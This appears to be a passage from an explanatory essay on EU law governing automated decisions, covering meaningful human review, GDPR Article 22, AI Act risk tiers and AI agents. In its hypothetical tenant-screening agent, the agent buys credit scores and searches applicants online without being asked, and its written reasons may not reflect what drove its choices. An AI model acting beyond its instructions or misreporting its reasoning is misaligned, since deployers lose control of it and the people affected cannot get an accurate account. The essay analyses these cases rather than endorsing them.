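The basic test comes from the 2018 guidelines, which the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. A controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

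The Dutch authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), works this out in much more detail and focuses on what reviewers can do in practice. In one example, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has told the manager how to correct the system. The draft also says that reviewers should be free to consider factors the algorithm left out and should not fear punishment for a mistake. They may also need to contact the person concerned, which Uber's reviewers in Kraków apparently did not do in the three cases where the Amsterdam court found their role symbolic.

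The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions, not a test of legal compliance. It proposes that reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, that they be able to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal, and that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions.

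The UK regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is stricter about coverage and requires somebody to review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement either. The ICO planned to publish the final version in winter 2026.

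An inspector who wanted to know whether the bank's loan officer makes a difference could put these requirements into six questions:

- Can she overturn a refusal on her own authority, and what happens to her if she does?
- Does she understand how the program reached its result, and can she obtain information that it did not have?
- How many minutes does she have for each file, and must she finish a minimum number a day?
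- Does she review every case before the bank tells the applicant?
- How often does she overturn the program's result?
- If the bank secretly adds some wrong results to her files, how many does she notice?

The last check appears in both the Dutch draft (as "mystery shopping") and the Supervisor's checklist. Neither authority says how many planted errors a reviewer must catch or how many results the reviewer should overturn. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the rate of overturned results as a starting point for further investigation and says no single review time is right for every decision. The questions therefore make sham reviews easier to find, but they don't provide a bright-line test for whether a review is "meaningful".

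The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on automated recruitment, reports that most of the employers it dealt with believed their software only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the managers often concentrated on high scorers. In the regulator's case study, a manager is trained to review every candidate but only glances at those the tool marks red before rejecting them. These rejections are solely automated decisions, even though the same manager reads the candidates marked green and makes a human decision about them.

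The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or admit that the software decides and provide the legal safeguards. An EU employer that admits this must first qualify for an exception, so it has more to gain than a British employer from insisting that its manager decides.

### What reviewers did in experiments

The largest experiment on hiring and lending comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some worked without AI, while others received recommendations from one of two AI systems, one that discriminated and one designed to be fairer.

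The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Deference to the AI doesn't explain all of this, since an earlier account from the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) says that overseers largely ignored its advice. A reviewer can add her own prejudice by ignoring a fair recommendation or pass on the program's prejudice by accepting an unfair one.

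The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which summarises the experiment, adds that employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. Better training in how the software works would not change this tendency.

The experiment measured discrimination, which may be the hardest thing for a reviewer to catch. A loan officer who reads one file at a time can spot a misplaced comma in an applicant's income, but she can hardly notice that the program refuses foreign applicants slightly too often, because that pattern appears only when hundreds of files are compared. Sampling and analysing decision logs, as the checklist proposes, is better suited to that problem than adding another reviewer.

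Studies of doctors show more direct effects of wrong advice. In one that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists chose correctly in about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 45%.

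Explaining a program's recommendations does not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. In one experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. They chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. An employer who adds short explanations to a program's output may satisfy a regulator's demand for information while making reviewers less critical.

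Offices can also discourage reviewers from correcting mistakes they see. Polish employment counsellors could change the category an algorithm assigned to a job-seeker, but rarely did. According to research that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites, one of the tool's designers warned staff during training that they would have to explain any corrections, which the ministry would check. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes, and many counsellors had too much work to examine the results closely.

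Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, he argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system. He proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and letting the public review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

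Green's proposal would treat oversight like any other safety measure that needs testing. Article 14 requires a system that people can effectively oversee, but it doesn't expressly require the bank to measure how many errors its employees catch.

### Where reviewers helped

Human reviewers have also corrected many automated results. EU countries compare airline passengers' data with databases and risk criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. Reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison were false matches, according to Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 that the CJEU cited in its 2022 judgment on the system. The reviewers may have made mistakes too, but without them police would have had to treat several innocent travellers as suspects for every genuine match.

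In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers could check the score against other information, including what the caller had said.

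A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women, allocated human review by risk. Normally two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software marked suspicious areas and sent most images to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Results from 2025 showed 338 detected cancers in that group and 262 in the similarly large control group, with 44% less reading work. The trial compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software alone. It does show that reviewers can focus their time on the riskiest cases, whereas Article 22 gives a bank a reason to spread that time over every refusal.

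In each of these successes, the reviewers either had information that the machine lacked or faced a machine that was often wrong. The loan officer with two and a half minutes and the program's own summary has extra information only if she phones someone to get it. As programs improve, reviewers also have fewer errors to correct.

### If the program is usually right

Suppose the program gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The officer overturns a share *h* of the wrong results and, by mistake, a share *f* of the right ones. The error rate after her review is then:

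Errors after review = e × (1 − h) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose a human reviewer catches half of a program's errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct results. If the program is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 errors and introduces 27, reducing the total from 100 to 77. If a better program is wrong in only 20 cases, she corrects 10 errors and introduces about 29, raising the total from 20 to about 39. At these rates, her review reduces errors only if the program is wrong in more than about 5.7% of cases.

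She could avoid this by overturning fewer results as the program improves. There is evidence that people defer more to better systems, but they may also pay less attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs each with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better system put in less effort and assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. In the formula, *f* falls, but so does *h*, and the reviewer misses more of the errors that justify paying her.

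Overriding a fairly good system often makes decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations about releasing defendants before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A rule that gives every judge the same discretion therefore permits overrides by both groups.

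Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI outperformed people. Most of these experiments used much weaker systems than those of 2026, so the AI probably outperforms people more often now. An AI agent, which chooses its own steps towards a goal, may also act too quickly for anyone to review each step.

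Under Article 22, a bank that wants to prove its reviews are real therefore benefits when its officers overturn some refusals, whether or not they should. If it sets them a target of 5%, it can make itself legally safer while making its decisions worse. An overturn rate near zero is just as hard to interpret, since the program may be excellent or the officer may have stopped reading. An inspector can learn more from whether officers catch planted errors, because the bank knows the right answers in those cases, but this only tests for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of.

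The EDPS says in its checklist that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, an institution should deal with the risks before putting it into use. That is sensible, but it means that reviewers should mostly work with systems that rarely need them. With these systems, reviewers find it hardest to stay alert and a careless override does the most damage.

The argument from accuracy has two weaknesses, though. It depends on knowing the program's error rate, but a lender cannot find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It also treats all errors as equally bad. An officer who reviews only refusals cannot add wrongful refusals, because she can only uphold a refusal or grant the loan. The loans she grants by mistake mostly cost the bank money, although borrowers who cannot repay suffer too. For applicants, such a review may be worth having even if it increases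 the total number of errors.

### Dignity, contestability and responsibility

Defenders of human review can also reply, in line with the French commission of 1975, that it has purposes besides catching errors. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that human discretion may protect dignity, though it admits that discretion can also introduce bias. On this view, the woman who asked for €5,000 deserves to have a person consider her case, even if that person predicts repayment no better than the program does.

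*Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, traces a link between human intervention and fairness to two CJEU rulings, the passenger data judgment and SCHUFA. Fairness can include more than the right result. Someone contesting a refusal needs a person who can understand an objection the form didn't allow for, such as that an unpaid invoice belonged to her former husband.

These are good reasons for a real hearing, but not for a nominal one. An applicant has not had much consideration if a reviewer she never hears from spends two and a half minutes on her file. If a court accepts the review as real, she also loses the safeguards in Article 22(3).

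If an employee decides, the applicant can ask her for reasons and a manager can hold her to account, but she may also be blamed for a system that she did not choose and had no time to check. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to claim money back from benefit recipients, employees were formally responsible for validating the debt notices. The EDPS recounts that many of them processed notices without proper review, because management's targets rewarded the number of notices more than their accuracy. Their involvement made it look as if somebody had taken responsibility. Under the GDPR, the bank remains liable as the controller whether or not an employee reviews the decision.

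If the aim is to respect applicants' dignity and let them contest decisions, listening to applicants matters more than looking at every file. An officer who talks to the 18 applicants who object that day starts with information the program did not have, though the other 582 get no hearing.

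## What happens to systems that fit no category?

Suppose a bank's website has an assistant that helps people fill in loan applications. A woman enters her income and rent, the assistant tells her that people with similar figures rarely get the loan, and she closes the page. The bank might have lent her the money, but it never made a decision about her. She therefore has no refusal to object to, and Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, probably does not apply.

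The AI Act's high-risk duties probably do not apply either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude such assistants from the credit-scoring entry on the Act's list if they take no part in the assessment. This holds even if they tell applicants how an answer affects the chance of approval. The bank must still tell the woman that she is dealing with a machine, and the rest of the GDPR applies. But a program that presents its output as advice can keep her from getting a loan without being subject to the main duties of either law.

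### Effects without a decision

An online marketplace for cleaners might move a cleaner one place down its search results each time she answers a message late. Each move has little effect, but after a year few customers scroll far enough to find her. To use Article 22, she would have to identify a decision that significantly affected her, and there is no obvious one. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed this problem with Uber's prices by considering the whole series of small decisions together. The cleaner could make the same argument if most of her income comes from that marketplace.

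Filtering can also happen so early that people never learn of it. Suppose a social network shows an advertisement for a warehouse manager mostly to men, because its software has found that men click on such advertisements more often. Even if a recruiter reads every application carefully, that doesn't help the women who never saw the advertisement.

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Binns and Veale analyse processes in which several automated and human stages lead to an outcome, which they call multi-stage profiling. An early automated stage can rule out an outcome whatever a person does later, and a lawyer who looks only at the final stage will miss this. Binns and Veale also ask where in the chain the decision lies, and whether human review is adequate if most people get it but some do not.

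Binns and Veale also ask whether Article 22 concerns the effects a system could have or only those it does have. A bank's fraud filter might check 10,000 payments a day and block 20. If possible effects count, the bank needs an exception before it checks any payment. If only actual effects count, it needs one just for the 20 blocked payments, but it cannot know beforehand which those will be. They expect courts and regulators to struggle to find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic cases.

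Two years later, the SCHUFA judgment settled which step counts as the decision when a lender draws strongly on a score it has bought. The judgment does not help with the job advertisement, because the recruiter never decides anything about the women who did not apply.

A whole group can lose out in a similar way. A supermarket's software might end home delivery in twelve postcode areas where orders are small. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed Binns and Veale's article for Jotwell, explains that a statistical profile is often not personal data, because it describes a pattern that many people share. In her account, Article 22 matters once an organisation applies the pattern to someone it has singled out. The supermarket has singled nobody out, so a disabled resident would have to rely on other law, such as a ban on discrimination, even though she may suffer as much as if the company had refused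 her by name.

### Uses that nobody listed

The gaps in the AI Act come mainly from Annex III, whose list of high-risk uses the Commission calls exhaustive. The list includes programs that price health insurance but not programs that decide whether an insurer will pay for an operation, because the Commission distinguishes assessing risk from checking a claim. A patient whose claim is rejected by such a program would be better protected by Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers any kind of significant decision and has stricter rules for medical data.

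The Commission draws similar distinctions within lending. A program that calculates a credit score is high-risk, but a separate program that uses the score to set the interest rate is not, even though the difference between 6% and 14% may determine whether somebody can afford the loan. The high-risk list also excludes scoring for special loans, such as those for travel, and checking an owner's creditworthiness when she backs a loan to her company.

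A provider can also stay out of the high-risk tier by describing its product narrowly. Suppose a company sells software that compares documents, and its terms forbid customers to use it for recruitment. If its sales video shows the software ranking CVs, the ban does not keep the software out of the tier, because the European Commission looks at how the provider presents the product as a whole. But if the manuals, contracts and advertising all clearly exclude recruitment, the software is apparently not high-risk, even if the company suspects that some customers rank CVs with it.

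A customer may also change the use after the sale. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* gives the example of software that plans shifts. The software may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, but it can easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. If a supermarket makes this change, for instance by adding each cashier's speed at the till, it becomes the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act.

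The supermarket would then have to document and test a system it did not build. The original provider normally has to help, unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A clause excluding high-risk uses can therefore spare the seller both the documentation and testing and the duty to help, and it can leave the customer with duties it cannot fulfil.

### How often is the tier unclear?

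Before the Act was final, appliedAI (2023), a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in companies, made the first sizeable count. It tried to classify 106 systems for ordinary business functions under the drafts available at the time. It considered 19 high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, and could not classify the other 42. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how those 42 were classified. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk, while seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

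Those figures are now mostly of historical interest. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the analysis mainly covered industrial systems and could not take the Article 6(3) exemption into account.

The institute's newer study applied the final Act to 628 German AI start-ups. A language model sorted 2,451 uses from public descriptions, and people with legal expertise checked the results. They could not classify 69 start-ups, or 11%. The classification often depended on where a customer would use the product. Software that predicts battery faults, for example, might be harmless in one setting but perform a safety function in critical infrastructure.

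The drop from 40% to 11% may not be progress, because the two figures count different things. The 2023 study classified individual systems, while the newer one classified each start-up by its riskiest use. A firm with one plainly high-risk product may therefore count as classified even if its other products are unclear.

The same choice affects the study's main finding, that 25.4% of the classifiable start-ups were high-risk. The institute concludes that the Commission's 2021 estimate, under which 5% to 15% of AI *applications* would be high-risk, does not hold for German start-ups. That does not follow. The average start-up had about four uses. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, the share of start-ups with at least one would be:

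1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25%

The finding is therefore consistent with a share of 7%, which is well within the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher, because high-risk uses tend to cluster in the same firms, but the published percentages do not show how much higher.

In *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner studied the people who have to classify AI systems, giving 78 employees of a large industrial company an online tool that led them through the Act's questions about their own AI projects. In the first round, some participants misread the question about prohibited practices and described how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for. In the second round, 21 of 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether EU product law required an outside body to assess their product.

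Participants were more confident when a system had one clear purpose and struggled with products that had many functions or were still changing. The study measured difficulty and confidence, so it does not show how many participants chose the wrong tier. There seems to be no comparable count of unclear cases under Article 22.

### Models without a purpose

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems by the purpose their providers intended. This works for a program that scores borrowers, but a language model can write a poem, rank CVs or assess a benefit claim, depending on what the user types. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made such models hard to leave out, legislators added a separate set of rules for them alongside the risk tiers.

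Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data, with exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this figure as the point where duties for general-purpose models begin, but that is true only of the stricter duties.) Engineers estimate the number of operations, C, from the number of adjustable values in the model, N, and the number of word fragments in its training text, D:

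C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 100 billion adjustable values, trained on 16 trillion word fragments, takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. Training the same model on 17 trillion fragments takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over it. The two models would probably be almost equally capable, but only the second model's developer has to notify the Commission.

The threshold is thus a bright-line rule inside a law that otherwise grades risk, though it allows some flexibility. A provider above it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The threshold also measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability halves each year. A model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2026, well below the threshold, could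 then match one that needed 10²⁵ in 2024. The Commission may amend the threshold, but it would first have to notice that training had become more efficient.

These rules apply to the model. A company that builds a product on it must still find the right tier for that product, and the institute observes that the Act's assumption of one intended purpose per use does not always hold. The European Commission's draft guidelines address this by treating a general-purpose *system* as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains.

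### An agent that looks for tenants

An AI agent makes these questions harder because it chooses its own steps. Imagine that a letting agency types, "Find good tenants for the flat in Station Road and arrange viewings." Three hundred people have enquired, and the agent does the following:

| Step | People left | Would this step be on the AI Act's list by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Discards incomplete enquiries | 200 | No |
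| Asks for payslips and drops people who do not reply within a day | 120 | No |
| Buys credit scores and estimates who can pay the rent | 40 | Yes, as a creditworthiness check |
| Ranks the rest by the tone of their messages and what it finds about them online | 6 | Probably not |

The landlord meets the last six applicants and picks one. She makes a real human decision about those six, but software alone has turned down the other 294. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* points out that a single instruction can set off such a chain with no human decision at any step.

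The agency could argue that the agent only prepared the landlord's choice. The CJEU's reasoning in the SCHUFA case makes that a weak argument, since the landlord never saw the other 294 names. The agent made the decision about each of those people when it dropped them. It is less certain whether that decision was significant. Losing one flat matters little where hundreds are available, but it matters a lot in a city with a housing shortage, especially if most agencies there use the same agent.

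An applicant could then demand the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her. A conventional scoring program applies the same formula to everyone, but an AI agent may have weighed tone heavily in one case and a search result in the next. The reasons it writes down afterwards may not be what determined its choice, so the agency needs a log of what the agent did at each step to answer truthfully.

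### Who is responsible for what the agent does?

Under the GDPR, the letting agency is the controller. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, issued guidance on agents on 18 February 2026, according to Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*. Under that guidance, an agent may carry out the processing, but the organisation that deploys it and determines its purposes and essential means remains responsible, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. The letting agency is therefore responsible for the online searches, even though nobody there asked for them. The British regulator takes the same position and stresses that agents have no legal personality, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic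 AI*.

The company that runs the agent as a service will usually be a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* says that when an agent consults another organisation's register, one controller may be passing data to another. Pearl Cohen notes that these roles can be unclear or shift during processing. For instance, if the company running the agent kept the rejected applications to improve its own product, it would become a controller for that use.

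The letting agency must tell applicants about new recipients of their data and new automated decisions. This is difficult when an AI agent picks its own sources, because it may consult a register on Tuesday that it did not use on Monday. The simplest solution is to restrict the agent to a fixed set of sources and actions, but this removes some of the reason for using an agent.

Under the AI Act, the developer of the language model is the provider of a general-purpose model, the company that built the agent is the provider of an AI system, and the letting agency is the deployer. Annex III's list of high-risk uses does not include choosing private tenants. Housing counts as an essential service, but McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that this alone does not make a system high-risk unless it also has one of the listed uses.

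The credit check does fit a category, because the European Commission treats a score that determines access to housing as high-risk. The Commission also treats linked components as a single system if they jointly influence a decision for a listed purpose, and it explicitly applies this rule to AI agents. One credit check can therefore make the whole chain high-risk. If the agency tells the agent to skip the check and rely on tone and search results, the agent may no longer be classed as high-risk, even though most applicants would probably prefer to have their payslips reviewed.

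Suppose the agent's provider excluded credit checks in all its materials. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a deployer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's role. But the letting agency asked only for "good tenants", and the agent itself decided to buy credit scores, so it is unclear whether anyone changed the purpose. A regulator could say that the agency should have foreseen the check. That is reasonable for credit scores, but less so for a step that nobody would have expected.

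### The same agent in a benefits office

Benefit claims fit the tiers much better. A city might use an agent to handle housing benefit from application to payment, including translating and summarising documents, looking for signs of fraud, calculating the amount and recommending a result. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, so the agent is high-risk almost regardless of what else it does.

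The Commission would exempt a separate translation tool, and a summariser if the official also reads the relevant information. Neither tool is exempt when it forms part of a single system that influences the decision. A system that flags claims for investigation is high-risk even if an official then takes over, because the flag can delay or stop a payment. In private lending, by contrast, the high-risk list excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. A program that only chooses which official handles a file is not high-risk.

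If the agent pays or refuses claims by itself, the city, as the controller, will usually need a law that authorises such decisions under Article 22. The tenant agent is harder to classify because its users can describe almost any goal, and the legislature listed credit checks but not the choice of a tenant.

### Courts, legislators and the Commission

A court can fill a gap in Article 22 by reading its words in light of their purpose, as the CJEU did when it counted a score as a decision, but this can take years. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024) notes that Germany's Bundesgerichtshof reached the opposite result under the 1995 Directive in January 2014, because a person ultimately made the lending decision. The CJEU's judgment came almost ten years later.

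The AI Act lets the Commission expand the list of high-risk uses without a lawsuit. The Commission reviews the list every year under Article 112, and under Article 7 it can add a use by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and only the legislature can add a ninth.

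| Gap | Who acted | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that lenders rely on | CJEU | OQ's complaint, October 2018 | Judgment, December 2023 | 5 years 2 months |
| General-purpose models | Legislature | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | First duties, August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| Generators of intimate images | Legislature | Proposal for the AI Omnibus, November 2025 | Ban applies, December 2026 | 1 year |
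| Uses missing from Annex III | Commission | AI Act in force, August 2024 | First review, May 2026 | No change |

These comparisons are rough because the starting points differ, but the legislature was clearly faster than the court. It had an advantage in both cases because members only had to add to a bill already under negotiation. The legislature can loosen the rules just as quickly. The law that banned these image generators also postponed the high-risk duties.

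The Commission has been slower. It has left the list unchanged. It published its draft guidelines late, then extended the consultation by a month past the June deadline that Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) reported in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*.

A court judgment is slow, but it has advantages over a new list entry. The CJEU's reading of "decision" covers any score on which somebody draws strongly, including scores for purposes no legislator has thought of. It also interprets a rule that already bound companies when they acted, whereas a new entry for tenant screening would cover only that use, and only from a future date.

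But companies adapt to judgments too. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, funded by more than 85 companies, suggests ways for businesses to distinguish themselves from SCHUFA. A lender can give an outside score only moderate weight, set the risk parameters itself, or buy scores from several agencies. If a bank refuses everyone who gets bad scores from two out of three agencies, each agency can say that its score did not determine the result. A court could extend the SCHUFA reasoning to that arrangement, but somebody would have to bring another case. A court would also struggle to identify a decision about the women who never saw the job advertisement, whereas a legislature could regulate the advertising software.

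### What happens as AI becomes more capable

Article 22's prohibition does not depend on accuracy. If the bank's program improves from 100 wrongful refusals per 1,000 applications to one, the bank still needs the same exception. The prohibition therefore holds when the commercial pressure to automate is greatest. It also holds when the program is better than any loan officer, and some applicants will then get a worse result because a human decided.

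The scope of other parts of Article 22 does change with capability. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, a bank can rely on the contract exception only if no less intrusive method would be equally effective. A loan officer's decision may be equally effective while she is about as good as the program. Once the program is clearly better, the bank can argue that no alternative is equally effective, so the exception covers more decisions without any change to its text. Greater reliance has the opposite effect, because if lenders draw more strongly on better scores, more scores become automated decisions under the SCHUFA test and so fall under Article 22.

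Improvements to a system affect a graded risk assessment more directly. The bank's scoring program stays on the list no matter how accurate it becomes, but a lower error rate makes it easier for the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable. The Commission can also remove a use from the list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

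Easing the duties is sensible if the harm has fallen, but a lower error rate does not guarantee that. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 400 of 10,000 applicants, or 4%. A better version wrongly refuses only 1%, so lenders use it for 100,000 applicants and it wrongly refuses 1,000. Each applicant's risk has fallen by three quarters, but two and a half times as many people are wronged. Gasiola and colleagues give a similar warning about social media, where harms that look negligible in each post can add up to a serious risk.

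New abilities also have no record of harm. If an agent has completed 1,000 test cases without a serious error, its provider could report a risk of zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a cautious assessor can instead use an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still plausible given the evidence. After 1,000 independent cases without an error, that bound is about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that handles a million cases a year would make about 3,000 serious errors annually. The AI Act does not specify which figure the provider must use.

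A model's risk grade can also rise as the model becomes more capable. A model that becomes good at breaking into computer systems may endanger every patient in a hospital without making a decision about any of them, so Article 22 would not apply to it. If the model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider must test for that ability and reduce the danger.

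## Which approach is better in principle?

Whether a legislature should write a rule or a standard depends partly on what each costs. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) points out that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

His argument amounts to an inequality. The rule is the cheaper choice if:

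R + N × (r + x) < S + N × (s + y)

Writing the rule costs *R*, writing the standard costs *S*, and *N* is the number of cases. Working out what the law requires in one case costs *r* under the rule and *s* under the standard. The average harm from wrong outcomes is *x* under the rule, because it covers too much or too little, and *y* under the standard, because people misjudge what it requires.

Suppose a detailed rule on consumer credit costs €3 million more to write than a vague standard but saves each lender €10,000 in legal advice. If both lead to the same number of wrong outcomes, the rule saves money overall if more than 300 lenders use it.

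The case for governing AI decisions by rules depends on how many organisations use similar systems for similar purposes, and for how long, more than on how many decisions each system makes. A lender that refuses 10,000 people with one program has to work out the law roughly once. A rule is probably worth drafting for credit scoring, screening job applicants and suspending accounts, but probably not for an AI agent that picks different steps for every flat it lets. If technical change forces the legislature to rewrite the credit rule every three years, the work of drafting each version has to be justified by only three years of use.

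The economic argument doesn't necessarily favour Article 22 of the GDPR over the AI Act. For Kaplow, a law is a rule to the extent that its content is set before people act. The AI Act does this for credit scoring by putting it on a list. Article 22 left the word "decision" open, and nobody could be sure it covered a credit agency's score until the SCHUFA judgment in December 2023.

Kaplow also treats timing and detail as separate questions, so a rule doesn't have to be crude. A legislature could forbid automated refusals but exempt small sums and customers who already have another offer. The rule would then forbid fewer harmless refusals, but it would be longer and leave more borderline cases to argue about.

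### An invented lender

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and refuses 10,000 of them by machine. Of the people it refuses, 600 would have repaid, so their refusals are wrong, though a real lender could not observe this number. The lender then buys a better model, which still refuses 10,000 people but only 300 of them wrongly.

Under a graded assessment, this is a large improvement. The share of refusals that are wrong falls from 6% to 3%. If a wrongful refusal costs an applicant €800 on average, for instance because she must borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, the yearly harm falls from €480,000 to €240,000. The program stays in the high-risk tier, but its provider can more easily call the residual risk acceptable.

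Under Article 22, the lender needed an exception for its 10,000 automated refusals before, and it still needs one now.

If the lender has no exception, a loan officer must really decide every refusal. Assume that she spends half an hour on each, costs €40 an hour, and corrects half of the wrongful refusals. If the lender has an exception, it need only review the refusals that applicants contest. Assume that 20% of wrongly refused applicants contest, along with 2% of the others. The officer spends an hour on each contested refusal because she talks to the applicant, and she corrects 80% of the wrongful ones because she learns more.

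| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals without any review | 600 | 300 |
| Left after review of contested refusals | 504 | 252 |
| Left after review of every refusal | 300 | 150 |
| Cost of reviewing contested refusals | €12,320 | €10,160 |
| Cost of reviewing every refusal | €200,000 | €200,000 |

The better model with no review leaves as many people wrongly refused as the old model with full review. Full review also becomes less cost-effective as the model improves. It corrects 204 more refusals than contested review does with the old model, at an extra cost of about €920 each, but only 102 more with the better model, at about €1,860 each.

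These figures make full review look better than it is, because they leave out any bad loans the officer might grant. If she wrongly approved 3% of the people whom the better model had rightly refused, the lender would make 291 bad loans. At a loss of €2,500 each, it would lose about €730,000, far more than the cost of her time.

The results of contested review depend heavily on how many people contest. If half of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the others did, it would leave 180 wrongful refusals and cost about €25,000. That is close to the result of full review and costs an eighth as much. If only one in twenty wrongly refused applicants contested, the officer would correct just 12 of the 300 wrongful refusals.

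### The case for rights

The comparison so far counts mistakes and money but leaves out who is wrongly refused. The 300 people whom the better model wrongly refuses need not all be among the 600 whom the old model wrongly refused. Suppose only 100 of them are, and the old model would have given the other 200 loans. Switching models then spares 500 people a wrongful refusal but imposes one on 200 others. If most of those 200 are recent immigrants with short credit histories, they can fairly ask why they should be wrongly refused so that everybody else is treated better.

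The reply is that the 500 would have had the same complaint if the lender had kept the old model, and nobody has a right to whichever model happens to suit them. This seems correct, but it is much less convincing if the people who lose out share a trait such as ethnic origin, or if nobody at the lender would listen to them.

According to Orwat and colleagues, a Finnish tribunal found in a case about automated credit decisions that statistics about other people are an inadequate basis for judging one person's creditworthiness. On that view, halving the program's errors doesn't answer the complaint, because the lender still hasn't assessed the applicant herself. But loan officers generalise too. An officer who trusts applicants with steady jobs does so because earlier borrowers with steady jobs repaid. The officer can at least notice, though, something unusual about an applicant that the program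 has no field for.

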